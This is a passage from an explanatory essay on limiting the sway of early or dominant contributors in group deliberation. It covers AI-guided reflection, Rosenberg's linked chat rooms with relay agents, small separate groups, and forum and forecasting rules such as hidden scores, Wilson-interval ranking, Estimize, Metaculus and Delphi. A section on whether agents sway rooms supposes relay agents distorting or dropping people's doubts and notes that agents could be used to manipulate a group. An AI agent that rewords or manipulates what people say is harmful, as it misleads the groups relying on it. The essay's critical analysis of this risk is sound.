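Another way to help is to prepare people before others can influence them. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policy questions, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public. Where possible, each group included at least one supporter and one opponent.

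Before the chat, some people spent seven minutes with an AI chatbot that asked them what they thought, which of their beliefs they knew to be true and which they only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. The researchers told the chatbot to stay neutral and not to push people to change their minds. A second group answered similar questions in writing on their own, and a third group watched an unrelated video.

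A language model then scored each message on qualities such as how well the writer justified their position and how respectfully they treated counterarguments. About 62% of the groups that had talked to the chatbot scored above the typical group that had watched the video. Written reflection did not clearly change the groups' scores. The chatbot raised scores mainly in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

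The chatbot seemed to improve the messages of weaker and stronger contributors alike, while written reflection mainly improved those of people who already scored well. This is encouraging for less confident members, but the scores measure the quality of people's messages, not how much they took part or whether anyone listened. The same AI model, Gemma 4, guided the reflection and scored the chats, so the scores might favour the style of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues found the scores consistent when they compared them with another model's and had people check 108 messages.

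People who had talked to the chatbot changed their opinions more before the discussion, and less during it, than people who had watched the video. During the discussion, the chatbot users moved by an average of 0.55 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.70 for the video watchers. From start to finish, the two sets of people moved by similar amounts (0.73 and 0.79 points).

If people's opinions change less during a chat, a dominant talker has less chance to sway them. But the gap between the most opposed members of a group also narrowed more after the chatbot (0.56 points) than after the video (0.37 points). Members may have found common ground, or one of them may have won over the others. To find out which happened, the researchers would have to trace whose starting opinion each group moved towards.

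## Splitting a large chat into small rooms linked by AI agents

If talkative people sway those who read their messages, giving everybody fewer readers could limit their influence. Conversational Swarm Intelligence, a system from Louis Rosenberg's company Unanimous AI, divides a large group into chat rooms of four to seven people. An AI agent in each room exchanges points with the agents in other rooms, so the whole group can still work on one question. The idea comes from schools of fish, in which each fish reacts only to its neighbours but a change of direction spreads through the whole school.

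### How a point gets from one room to another

*Conversational Swarm Intelligence, a Pilot Study* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2023) described the first version of this method. Every minute, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model summarised the discussion in one room and posted the summary in a neighbouring room, writing in the first person as if it were another member of the group.

Later versions can send a point from any room to any other. *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) describes a version used for basketball forecasts. A central program tracks which points each room has already seen and which way the room is leaning, then sends it a new point that challenges its view as strongly as possible. If a room expects the Minnesota Timberwolves to win easily, its agent will probably explain why they might not. The agents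 pass on only what people in other rooms have said.

Nobody votes at the end. A language model reads each person's messages and estimates which option they support and how strongly. In the basketball study, groups chose a team and decided whether to risk 10 or 20 points on it. The system scored the four options from −2 (20 points on Team A) to 2 (20 points on Team B) and calculated the group's forecast as

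F = −2w₁ − w₂ + w₃ + 2w₄

Here w₁ to w₄ are the shares of support for the four options. A result below −0.08 is a forecast for Team A, one above 0.08 is a forecast for Team B, and anything in between is a toss-up.

This method gives extra weight to people who sound confident. Suppose ten people lean towards Team A (−1 each) and six sound sure of Team B (+2 each). The forecast is (−10 + 12)/16 = 0.125, so the group picks Team B although most of its members prefer Team A. This helps if confident people know more, but if they merely have forceful personalities, the scoring restores some of the influence that the small rooms were supposed to remove.

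### Fewer readers, but a larger share of the room

In *Collective Superintelligence*, Rosenberg illustrates the expected benefit with 100 people split into 14 rooms. In a single chat, the first idea can set the direction for everybody. With 14 rooms, 14 first ideas appear at about the same time. Each must win support in its own room before competing with ideas from the others. A loud member directly reaches only six or seven people. People in other rooms can hear the argument only through an agent, without the speaker's rank or persistence behind it.

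However, a talkative person is more prominent in a small room. Suppose one person in a group of 48 writes four times as much as each of the others. In a single chat, they write 4 of every 51 messages, or about 8%. In a room of five, they write half. If they win the room over, its agent may present their opinion as the whole room's view. The central program might then send it widely, because it favours points that are new to other rooms and conflict with their views. One stubborn dissenter could therefore get more attention than in an ordinary chat.

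Linking the rooms also makes their errors more similar. If the links raise the correlation between 14 rooms' errors to 0.2, the rooms' average is only as accurate as the average of about four independent estimates (14/3.6). The links would then have to reduce each room's typical error by 47% to match the accuracy of separate rooms. They might do so when one person knows a decisive fact that everyone else needs, but they could easily fail to when all the rooms have much the same information.

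### More writing, spread more evenly

In the first pilot, about 25 student volunteers discussed ten questions, half in a single chat and half in five linked rooms. In the linked rooms, the average number of contributions per person was 30% higher (9.48 versus 7.28), and the variance between people was 7.2% lower. Variance usually grows when everyone writes more, so the 7.2% drop understates how much more evenly people contributed. Relative to the average, the standard deviation fell by about a quarter.

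Rosenberg and colleagues expected the system to reduce social influence bias, but they measured only participation. Eight of the ten questions were chess puzzles, which have a best move, but the researchers did not report how often groups found it with either method.

The 2023 paper that warned about early comments and strong personalities described a larger test with two sessions of 48 people. Participants wrote 51% more in linked rooms than in a single chat. The gap between the most and least active people was 37% smaller in characters written, but only about 13% smaller in messages sent. Most of the levelling was therefore in the length of people's messages rather than in how often they posted.

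Small rooms might have produced these changes without any agents. If 48 people each send one message a minute, everybody in a single chat has 47 new messages a minute to read, compared with four in a room of five. Both studies compared linked rooms only with a single crowded chat, so their results can't separate the effect of the agents from the effect of smaller rooms. More equal writing also doesn't guarantee more equal influence, because how much people write is only a rough guide to how much they sway others.

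In *Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI*, Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues made the same comparison for brainstorming. Two groups of about 75 people had 12 minutes to think of new uses for traffic cones and another 12 for toilet plungers. One group used a single chat first and then linked rooms, and the other did the reverse. In 147 survey responses, 75% preferred the linked rooms overall, and more than 80% felt more heard in them. Most also thought the linked rooms produced better answers, but the researchers did not count or rate the ideas.

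### Accuracy on jars, puzzles and ball games

*Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023) measured accuracy by having 241 people estimate the number of gumballs in a jar from a photograph, with ten possible answers. They answered a survey on their own and also discussed the question for four minutes in 47 linked rooms. The average person was off by 55%, the average of the survey answers by 25%, and the linked group by 12%.

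One group made one estimate of one jar, so the gap of 13 percentage points between the two group estimates could easily be due to chance, and another jar might reverse it. The study's significance test (p < 0.001) compares the linked group with the average individual, not with the survey average. The same people answered by both methods, so they had practice by the time they used the second.

The puzzle results are stronger because they cover many questions. Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, gave groups of about 35 people an intelligence test in which they had to find the missing piece of a visual pattern. The groups worked in seven linked rooms, with four minutes per question, and got 80.5% right. Other people who took the test alone averaged 45.7%, and none did as well as the average group.

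To estimate how much of this gain came from the agents, the researchers simulated rooms without them. They drew solo test papers at random, sorted them into six groups, took the most popular answer in each group and then the most popular of those answers. This method got 64.1% right. But the people in these groups never spoke to one another, so the 16-point difference combines the effects of talking within a room, hearing from other rooms and scoring people's conviction. The two-stage vote also discards information, since a group that splits 3 to 2 counts as much as a unanimous one.

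On one question in the puzzle study, a wrong answer had the most support at first, but the right one took a clear lead after 106 seconds. The researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it shows that a linked group can overturn an early lead, but not how often this happens.

Fantasy football, where people score points based on how real players perform, requires more planning. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations*, Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024) asked groups of 25 to 30 fans to choose five players within a budget, once a week for 11 weeks. Linked groups averaged 86.8 points, compared with 77.2 for the median individual and 74.2 for a team made up of the most popular individual choices. Everyone had filled in the individual survey before the discussion, so the groups had already thought about the problem once.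 The popular-choice team was also a weak comparison because it combined five separately popular players instead of following one plan, and it went over budget in two weeks.

Sports results are a tougher benchmark because betting odds already reflect a great deal of information. In *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task*, Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had groups of 20 to 25 fans predict baseball games. They emphasise the 27 "high confidence" picks, in which the group expected a team to win by at least 1.5 runs.

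| Baseball picks | Games | Correct | Expected from the betting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 27 | 21 (78%) | 57% |
| Low confidence | 32 | 13 (41%) | 53% |
| All | 59 | 34 (58%) | 55% |

Over all 59 games, the groups got only about two more right than expected from the odds. Schumann and colleagues suggest betting against the low-confidence picks, on the theory that these reflect a bias towards favourites. But dividing the games by confidence may merely have separated lucky picks from unlucky ones, so the pattern needs to be tested on new games.

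The 2026 basketball study covers new games in a different sport. Groups of 25 to 30 fans discussed 56 games and predicted which team would do better than the bookmakers' points spread, which is roughly an even bet. The researchers excluded six games as toss-ups. The groups got 31 of the other 50 right, or 62% (p = 0.059). That p-value is from a one-sided test, which considers only results better than chance. A two-sided test would give about 0.12.

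The researchers obtained a stronger result, 26 out of 38 (68%), by leaving out the 12 games with the least conversation. They don't say whether they chose this cut-off in advance. They also compare the 68% with 54.8% for Polymarket, a large prediction market, but the groups' figure for all 50 games is 62%.

Each fan also made a private pick before every chat. The 43 people who made at least 12 such picks were right 52% of the time on average, and the linked groups did better than 36 of them. But Rosenberg and colleagues don't report how often the majority of the private picks was right, which would show whether the discussion improved on a simple vote.

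All of these studies have authors from Unanimous AI, often with co-authors from Carnegie Mellon University. Unanimous AI's *Hyperchat AI* page advertises the system to businesses and lists the US Air Force among its users, so the company has a financial interest in good results. An independent team should repeat the studies and add groups that talk in the same small rooms without agents.

### Small groups that never hear from each other

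Small groups without agents would probably do well. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested separate groups of five in an audience of 5,180 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. People first answered eight questions on their own, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, they revised their own answers to all eight.

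The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete answer sheets. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of the 1,400 first answers from everyone in the 280 groups. A second chance to think doesn't explain this, because revision reduced the crowd's error by less than 3% on questions that the groups had not discussed.

Discussion made opinions more alike within each group but more different between groups. A few opinions from different groups were therefore more useful than the same number from one group. The average of five revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of all the first answers in the auditorium. AI agents that carry arguments from room to room would probably reduce these differences between groups.

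Dominant members can still sway their own group when a crowd is split up. Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 students and asked how they had reached agreement. The students gave the highest ratings, between 7.4 and 8.0 out of 10, to sharing arguments and reasoning together. Following the most confident speaker came next, at 6.0 to 6.9. But a confident person can mislead only the four others in their group, and confident people in different groups may push in opposite directions.

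The groups also did more than discard wild guesses. Navajas and colleagues applied seven simple rules to each group's first answers, including taking the median and following the most confident member, and the answers the groups agreed on were more accurate than any of the results.

The result is based on only about 30% of the possible groups, those with complete data, and they may have been more careful than the rest. The groups discussed only four questions, and the chat experiments with Mechanical Turk workers showed that whether discussion appears to help can depend on the questions chosen. Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, adds that one minute isn't long for five people to discuss anything, and would like another team to repeat the study. *Democratic Forecast* (2022), a follow-up on predicting future events, also reports an advantage for small groups,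 but it shares an author with the original study. Both studies used face-to-face discussion, so the advantage may be smaller in text chat.

Even so, Navajas and colleagues got a large improvement using only pens and paper. To justify the agents, linked rooms would have to be more accurate than separate rooms, not just more accurate than a survey or a crowded chat.

### Whether the agents sway the rooms

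An agent that speaks in every room could also sway the whole group, as a strong personality would. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that an agent can change what a room decides. Baseball fans met in separate rooms of four or five, and half the rooms, chosen at random, had an agent that searched the internet for relevant facts. The rooms swapped conditions after each question.

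The agents wrote 18% of the messages in their rooms, slightly less than the average person did. Rooms with an agent picked the winning team 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for rooms without one (p = 0.050), and their average error was 25% lower (p = 0.006). The agents made no clear difference when groups predicted the total number of runs.

These agents brought in new facts, whereas the agents in Conversational Swarm Intelligence only relay what people have said, so the experiment can't show how much a relay agent sways a room. It does show that one AI participant can affect a group's answer without dominating the conversation. It also shows that the developer's software can randomly assign agents to some rooms and not others, which a fair test of the relay agents would require.

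A relay agent can influence people through what it leaves out and how it words the rest. Suppose someone writes "I think the pitcher may be injured, but I'm not sure", and the agent tells another room that the pitcher is injured. Readers there can't see the original doubt. If the same language model runs every agent and often drops such doubts, it will make every room overconfident in the same way, and averaging the rooms' answers won't correct the error.

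Rosenberg acknowledges that people may trust an agent more than a human, which he calls "AI authority bias", and that someone could use agents to manipulate a group. The system therefore doesn't let agents act as moderators. Labels show which rooms a point came from, and a moving diagram reminds people that the agents are passing on other people's views. Organisers can check the agents' messages against the original conversations. These precautions are sensible, but none of the studies above measured how well they work.

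In the basketball study, participants could also see a graph of support for each option during each chat. It showed only their own room at first, then a few rooms, and finally the whole group. The researchers widened the view gradually to limit early influence, but seeing the whole group's running tally can encourage herding even if no individual dominates.

### Planting a message

Researchers could test the central claim by planting an early message at random, as Muchnik and colleagues did with votes. They would need to compare at least three arrangements: one large chat, separate small rooms, and small rooms linked by agents. Participants would first privately record an answer to a question with a known solution. An account that looked like an ordinary participant would then post a message supporting a randomly chosen answer. Control groups would get no planted message.

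Suppose 48 people are estimating a quantity, and the planted message moves everyone who reads it by 10 units. In a single chat, the group's average moves by 10. In eight separate rooms of six, the message reaches only one room, so the average moves by 10/8, or 1.25. In linked rooms, the effect depends on the agents. If they carried the point to the other seven rooms and it moved people there half as far, the average would move by (10 + 7 × 5)/8, or about 5.6. If Rosenberg's argument is right, the average in linked rooms should move by well under 10. The closer the movement is to 1.25, the better the small rooms contain one person's influence.

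The same design could test the influence of loud members as well as early ones. In some groups the planted account would post once, and in others it would repeat its view throughout the chat. People would give their final answers privately, so the software's judgement of who sounded confident couldn't affect the result. In a fourth arrangement, a simple program would copy messages between rooms word for word. This would show whether any effect came from sharing information or from the way the agents selected and reworded it.

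The test would need to be large, because each group produces only one final answer per question. If groups' final estimates typically vary by 10 units for other reasons, detecting a shift of 5 units would take, for each arrangement, about 63 discussions with a planted message and 63 without. Having each group answer several questions would keep the number of people manageable.

Half of the planted messages should support the right answer. If ideas in linked rooms spread on their merits, as Rosenberg argues, correct messages should spread further than wrong ones. If both spread equally far, the agents are passing ideas along without favoring correct ones. If neither spreads beyond its first room, the system protects the group from one person's mistake but also keeps it from learning what that person knows.

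## Hiding, delaying and reordering: rules that forums and forecasting sites use

A website can limit the influence of early contributions by changing what people see before they vote or answer, without splitting them into separate rooms. Most of these rules block only some of the ways early contributions sway later ones, and each takes something away from readers.

| Rule | Influence it reduces | Influence that remains | Main cost |
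|---|---|---|---|
| Hide scores for a set time | Following the displayed score | Page order and the comments themselves | Readers can't use scores to choose what to read |
| Shuffle comments and hide scores | Following the score, position bias | The comments themselves | Good comments are harder to find |
| Rank by a cautious estimate of the share of upvotes | Head start in number of readers | Herding, position bias | New comments start low on the page |
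| Give newer comments a boost | Early comments' hold on the top positions | Herding, position bias | Good older comments sink |
| Separate votes for quality and agreement | Popular opinions rising for that reason alone | Following either total | Voters make two judgements |
| Hide the crowd's forecast at first | Following the crowd | Comments and outside forecasts | Individual forecasts may be less accurate |

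### Hidden scores on Reddit and Hacker News

Since 2013, subreddit moderators have been able to hide the score of each new comment for between one minute and one day. Votes still count during that time, and readers can still sort comments by score, which shows them roughly which ones have the highest scores. The setting therefore weakens the influence of scores but does not reduce position bias.

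*How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* (Tausczik and Cupani, 2020) examined 226 subreddits about software and data science. Only 34 hid scores, typically for about an hour. The study matched these with 34 similar subreddits that showed scores. The last three rows of the table cover only posts that received a reply.

| | Scores visible | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that received a reply | 71% | 80% |
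| Replies with links, per post | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Poor replies (removed by moderators or scoring 0 or less), per post | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Blocks of code in replies, per post | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Tausczik and Cupani suggest that hidden scores make people more willing to join in but less willing to make an effort, because a visible score is a reward. The second effect is doubtful, since someone who posted code in a typical subreddit with hidden scores waited only about an hour for a public score, and the votes counted towards their reputation even while the score was hidden.

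Other differences between the communities may explain some of the results. Before matching, the subreddits that hid scores had about twice as many moderators, and more moderators may remove more comments. Matching can only balance differences that researchers have measured.

The researchers also expected hidden scores to shift attention away from early comments and so lead to longer debates, but found little or no evidence of this. They did not measure whether votes became more independent or whether better comments rose to the top, so the study can't show whether the setting reduces herding.

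Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, hid comment scores in 2011. Its founder, Paul Graham, wrote in *Poll* (pg, 2011) that he wanted to stop people trying to score points off one another. He thought the change had worked to some extent but had a downside. In his poll, 57% of 4,148 votes were for showing the scores again. Several readers said that long threads had become harder to skim, but one said that seeing comments with 50 to 100 points had discouraged them from adding their own, because few people would read it.

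Another reader had started to downvote more. They used to leave a comment alone if its score was already 0 or −1, assuming that its author knew people disapproved. Hiding scores can therefore remove restraint as well as herding. If ten people each think a comment deserves a score of −1 but can't see its score, they may all downvote it, bringing it to −9.

Hacker News kept comment scores mostly hidden. In the discussion of *Want Hacker News Comment Scores Back?* (HNPoints, 2011), one user pointed out that people could still see their own scores and that bad comments still appeared in grey. Another complained that newcomers could no longer use scores to learn how to behave. Tildes, a smaller forum, hid its vote counts for about a week and then restored them. In Tildes' *Comment vote counts are now visible again*, one user said the site had felt lonelier without them. These comments show what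 some users missed, but not how hiding scores affected the quality of voting.

### Random order

Reddit's "contest mode" shuffles the comments, hides their scores and collapses the replies, according to a notice quoted in *Contest Mode*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse. This prevents scores from influencing voters and stops any comment from keeping the advantage of a place near the top, but a comment posted late still has less time to collect votes.

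There is little evidence that contest mode improves discussion on Reddit. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) mentions that r/AmItheAsshole, the community that judges personal conflicts, ran its own small study and found that it did. That result is weak evidence without details of how the moderators judged quality.

The drawback is clearer. Readers find fewer good items near the top of a shuffled list, as they did in Lerman and Hogg's experiment. Contest mode therefore suits a vote with a deadline, such as a competition for the best product idea, better than a permanent reference page. The organisers can sort the entries by score once voting ends, so only the voters go without the ranking.

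### Ranking by the share of upvotes

Reddit's "best" order is meant to offset early comments' head start without hiding anything. Ranking by upvotes minus downvotes favours comments that many people have seen, so a comment with 4,500 upvotes and 4,000 downvotes would rank above one with 400 upvotes and no downvotes. Ranking by the share of upvotes can favour comments that few people have seen, because a single upvote is enough to give a comment 100%.

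The "best" order instead uses a cautious estimate of the share, the lower bound of the *Wilson interval*. This interval is a range of plausible values for the share of upvotes a comment would get from a very large number of voters. If p is the share so far and n is the number of votes, the lower bound is

[p + z²/(2n) − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

A larger z makes the estimate more cautious. The table uses 1.96, which gives a 95% interval.

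| Upvotes | Downvotes | Score | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.72 |
| 40 | 10 | 30 | 0.67 |
| 35 | 15 | 20 | 0.56 |
| 70 | 30 | 40 | 0.60 |

A comment with 10 upvotes and no downvotes ranks above one with 40 upvotes and 10 downvotes, although its score is a third as high. The last two rows show how the formula reduces the benefit of a head start. In both, 70% of voters liked the comment, but twice as many people voted in the second. The score doubles from 20 to 40, while the lower bound rises only from 0.56 to 0.60.

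The formula does not correct for herding. Suppose a comment would have received 35 upvotes and 15 downvotes from independent voters, but a high early score leads five of the downvoters to upvote it instead. The comment then has 40 upvotes and 10 downvotes, and its lower bound rises from 0.56 to 0.67. The lower bound would have risen less if twice as many people had voted independently in the original proportions.

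New comments also need readers before they can rise. A new comment starts with a lower bound of 0.21 or less and needs eight upvotes in a row to pass the comment with 40 upvotes and 10 downvotes. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* argues that late comments at the bottom of a busy page rarely get enough votes to move up.

The article recommends *Thompson sampling*, which deliberately gives comments of uncertain quality a chance to be seen. Each time someone opens the page, the site draws a random plausible value for each comment's share of upvotes and ranks the comments by these values. The value varies little for a comment with many votes but can vary widely for a new one.

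For example, suppose the site initially treats every possible share of upvotes as equally likely. A comment with no votes would then appear above one with 40 upvotes and 10 downvotes about 21% of the time, rising to about 38% after one upvote. Showing new comments near the top would gather some of the judgements that statistical correction of existing votes can't recover. However, some readers would see poor comments there, and their votes could still reflect herding if the scores were visible.

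### Giving newer comments a turn

Another solution is to account for a comment's age. According to its *FAQ*, Hacker News divides a comment's points by a power of its age and adjusts the ranking for other factors, such as moderators' decisions. If the power were 1.5, a nine-hour-old comment with 40 points would score 40/27, or about 1.5. A one-hour-old comment with two points would score 2 and rank higher.

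Lemmy, free software for running forums like Reddit, also uses time in its rankings. Its *Trending / Hot / Best Sorting algorithm* (2019) objects that Reddit's "best" order ignores time, so early comments collect upvotes while newer ones stay unseen at the bottom. It also calls for a logarithmic scale for votes, on which going from 10 votes to 100 counts for no more than going from 1 to 10, which limits the benefit of a snowballing score.

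These rules help readers find late comments, but earlier votes on those comments may still influence later ones. Boosting newer comments may also suit the day's news better than a technical question, where the best answer might be three years old.

### Separate votes for quality and agreement

On most forums, an upvote can mean "this is well argued" or "I agree". Since 2022, LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, has let people vote on the two separately in comment threads. Only the quality vote affects a comment's position on the page, so people can help a good argument rise while recording that they think its conclusion is wrong.

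Separating quality votes from agreement votes could keep unpopular views from sinking merely because most readers reject them. But both totals are visible, so people can herd on either. The separation would also achieve little if readers rated comments they agreed with as higher quality. A test would need to compare similar comments under one-vote and two-vote systems, and have people who had not seen the vote totals judge their quality.

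LessWrong users have long discussed early votes. *Meta*, a post on the site, described the random-vote experiment by Muchnik and colleagues and asked whether LessWrong had the same problem. It said the bias might be worse there because LessWrong, unlike the news site in the experiment, ranked comments by popularity.

Users of LessWrong and the EA Forum, a related site about doing good effectively, have suggested several ways to test whether early votes sway later ones. A program could cast random votes on new posts or hide the scores of randomly chosen articles. The site could also show half its readers a score slightly above the real one and the other half a score slightly below. One EA Forum user doubted that early votes mattered much, since most highly rated posts there were decent. That is some reassurance about the highly rated posts, but it doesn't show whether early downvotes buried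 good ones.

### Waiting for ten ratings

A site can also wait until it has several independent ratings before showing any. Lederrey and West (2018) proposed this in *When Sheep Shop* after studying BeerAdvocate and RateBeer, two beer-rating websites that show visitors a beer's average and its latest ratings.

The researchers looked for beers whose first rating was very high on one site (in the top 15% of first ratings there) and very low on the other (in the bottom 15%). They adjusted for differences in how generously each site's users rated beers over time. A beer's quality should be the same on both sites, so any later difference in its ratings might come from the first rating.

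A beer's second rating was about half a standard deviation higher on the site where its first rating was very high. Among beers with at least 20 ratings on each site, the two sites' averages still differed by 0.28 standard deviations. Beers with a poor start did not fully recover, unlike comments on the news site.

Part of the lasting gap may be arithmetic, because the average appears to include the first rating. If two beers' first ratings are three standard deviations apart, that alone makes their averages over 20 ratings differ by 0.15 standard deviations. The effect is smaller for beers with more ratings, and it can't explain the gap between second ratings.

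Different tastes on the two sites are another possible explanation. BeerAdvocate had a more American audience, and if its users liked a certain style more, both the first and later ratings would be higher there without any herding. Lederrey and West checked beer styles and countries of origin and found a fairly even balance overall. But the group with the most extreme first ratings contained only about 250 beers, too few to check individual styles well. For example, eight American double IPAs had their high first rating on BeerAdvocate and two on RateBeer.

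They propose hiding a product's ratings until it has ten. The first ten people would then rate it independently, and the eleventh would see an average much less affected by chance than any single rating. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the average of ten has a standard error of about 0.32. Later raters might still herd, but usually towards a better estimate.

The rule would have a major drawback for products that few people rate. Only 22% of the beers on BeerAdvocate had at least ten ratings, so the other 78% would have no visible rating. The rule would hide even more on the news site, where comments received about three votes each. Lederrey and West did not test the proposal, and they recommend an experiment in which some visitors see early ratings and others don't.

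### Hidden forecasts on Estimize

Forecasting sites can check whether such rules improve accuracy, because the right answer eventually becomes known. On Estimize, professional analysts, students and others forecast companies' earnings per share. In 2015, Da and Huang worked with the site to hide other users' forecasts from randomly chosen people, for randomly chosen stocks (*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, 2019). These "blind" users could still see the average forecast of Wall Street analysts.

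The researchers paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by another user who could see everything. For each of 103 earnings announcements, they compared the average of the blind forecasts with the average of the others. The blind average was closer to the truth in 62 of them, or 60%. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of the blind average winning at least 62 times would be about 2%. Da and Huang report a probability below 0.01%, but a simple count of wins doesn't support that figure.

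Individual blind forecasts were slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a cent per share, but they were more varied, so their errors cancelled out better. The same trade-off came up in the Zurich experiment, except that here the group's average got worse when people could see one another's forecasts.

In a pilot with 13 stocks, users who had made forecasts without seeing anyone else's could revise them immediately after the others were revealed. The average of the first forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Most of the differences were tiny. For Apple, the error was 7.44 cents before revision and 7.45 cents after. Revision reduced the error for the drug company Gilead by 2.9 cents, which offset almost all the small increases for other stocks, so the average error over the 13 stocks was 22.9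 cents both before and after.

In November 2015, because of the pilot results, Estimize began hiding other people's forecasts from all users until they had made their own. For the same 1,641 stocks, the site's average forecast beat Wall Street's 56.7% of the time before the experiments and 64.1% of the time in the year after the change. This comparison over time was not randomised, so other changes on the site or on Wall Street could have contributed to the improvement. The improvement was smaller, and not clearly distinguishable from chance, for stocks with more than 30 forecasts.

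Hiding forecasts also limits the influence of prominent users. Da and Huang found that people relied less on their own information when the page included forecasts from widely viewed users. How widely a user was viewed, allowing for who the viewers were, was not clearly related to the user's accuracy.

### Metaculus's delay

Metaculus asks people for the probability of future events and combines their answers into a Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. It hides this prediction from everyone for a while after a question opens. Metaculus says the delay is meant to stop the first few forecasts from having too much influence on later ones. Users can also hide the prediction in their settings.

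Under an older version of the rule, Metaculus hid the prediction until ten forecasts had come in. One person could meet this condition by forecasting ten times, and the prediction would then reflect only that person's opinion. According to a list of changes from Metaculus, the site therefore began to require forecasts from ten different people.

In one tournament, Metaculus hid the crowd's forecast for longer to help identify exceptional forecasters. Forecasters who can see the crowd's forecast can do well by copying it, so a good record is then weak evidence of their own skill.

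The delay prevents copying only during the opening period. Once the Community Prediction appears, later forecasters can follow it, and because recent forecasts carry more weight, independent answers gradually count for less. Recent forecasts deserve more weight when news arrives, but otherwise the weighting may replace independent judgements with copied ones. Metaculus could test this by keeping a separate median of the hidden-period forecasts and comparing its accuracy with that of a later median, on questions where little news arrived in between.

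### The Delphi method

The idea of answering first and looking afterwards is much older than these websites. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the *Delphi method* in the 1950s to collect expert opinion without a meeting. It usually works as follows:

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire privately.
2. An organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary, such as the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, often with reasons for unusual ones.
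3. The experts revise their answers privately.
4. After one or more further rounds, the organiser takes the median or average of the final answers.

Nobody speaks first or can dominate by talking more. Experts also can't give an answer extra weight for coming from a senior colleague. But they can still move towards the group's answer, so the final answers are not independent.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experimental evidence on Delphi groups in 1999. The groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate people's answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. Many of the studies used students instead of experts.

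This record is better than that of exchanging numbers alone, which hardly changed the group's error in either the Zurich experiment or the Estimize pilot. Delphi may do better because its organisers also pass on the reasons behind estimates. For example, an expert who learns that someone with an outlying estimate knows about a factory closure has better evidence than the median.

However, the organiser has considerable influence, because a summary can leave out the decisive reason or make a weak one sound strong. The method also takes time, and people may drop out between rounds. Keeping both the first and last answers would show how much of the final agreement existed before anyone saw the summary.

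### When hiding is worth the cost

Hiding earlier answers is more useful for people who want a group judgement than for readers who want a quick answer and would have to search through 60 replies to find it. It is also less useful for misleading questions, where visible counts seemed to help Frey and van de Rijt's groups.

A site could try to serve both groups by showing a comment's score only to people who have voted on it. Hacker News users discussed this in 2011, and one worried that people would vote just to see the score. A site could also hide scores until voting closes, but many forum threads never close.

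In a thread that stays open, choosing how long to hide scores involves a compromise. In the subreddits that Tausczik and Cupani studied, 48% of comments arrived within an hour of the post and 88% within a day. An hour's delay therefore leaves many later voters exposed to the scores, while a day's delay hides them during most of the discussion. Busier subreddits tended to choose shorter delays. Researchers don't know how well these delays match the timing of votes, because Reddit doesn't publish when votes are cast.

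Delaying the display of scores doesn't stop people from reading earlier comments, so the first reply can still set the subject, and earlier evidence can still leave later voters with little to add. A site can easily ask people to answer before they open the thread when the answer is a number, as on Estimize, but writing a paragraph takes much more effort.
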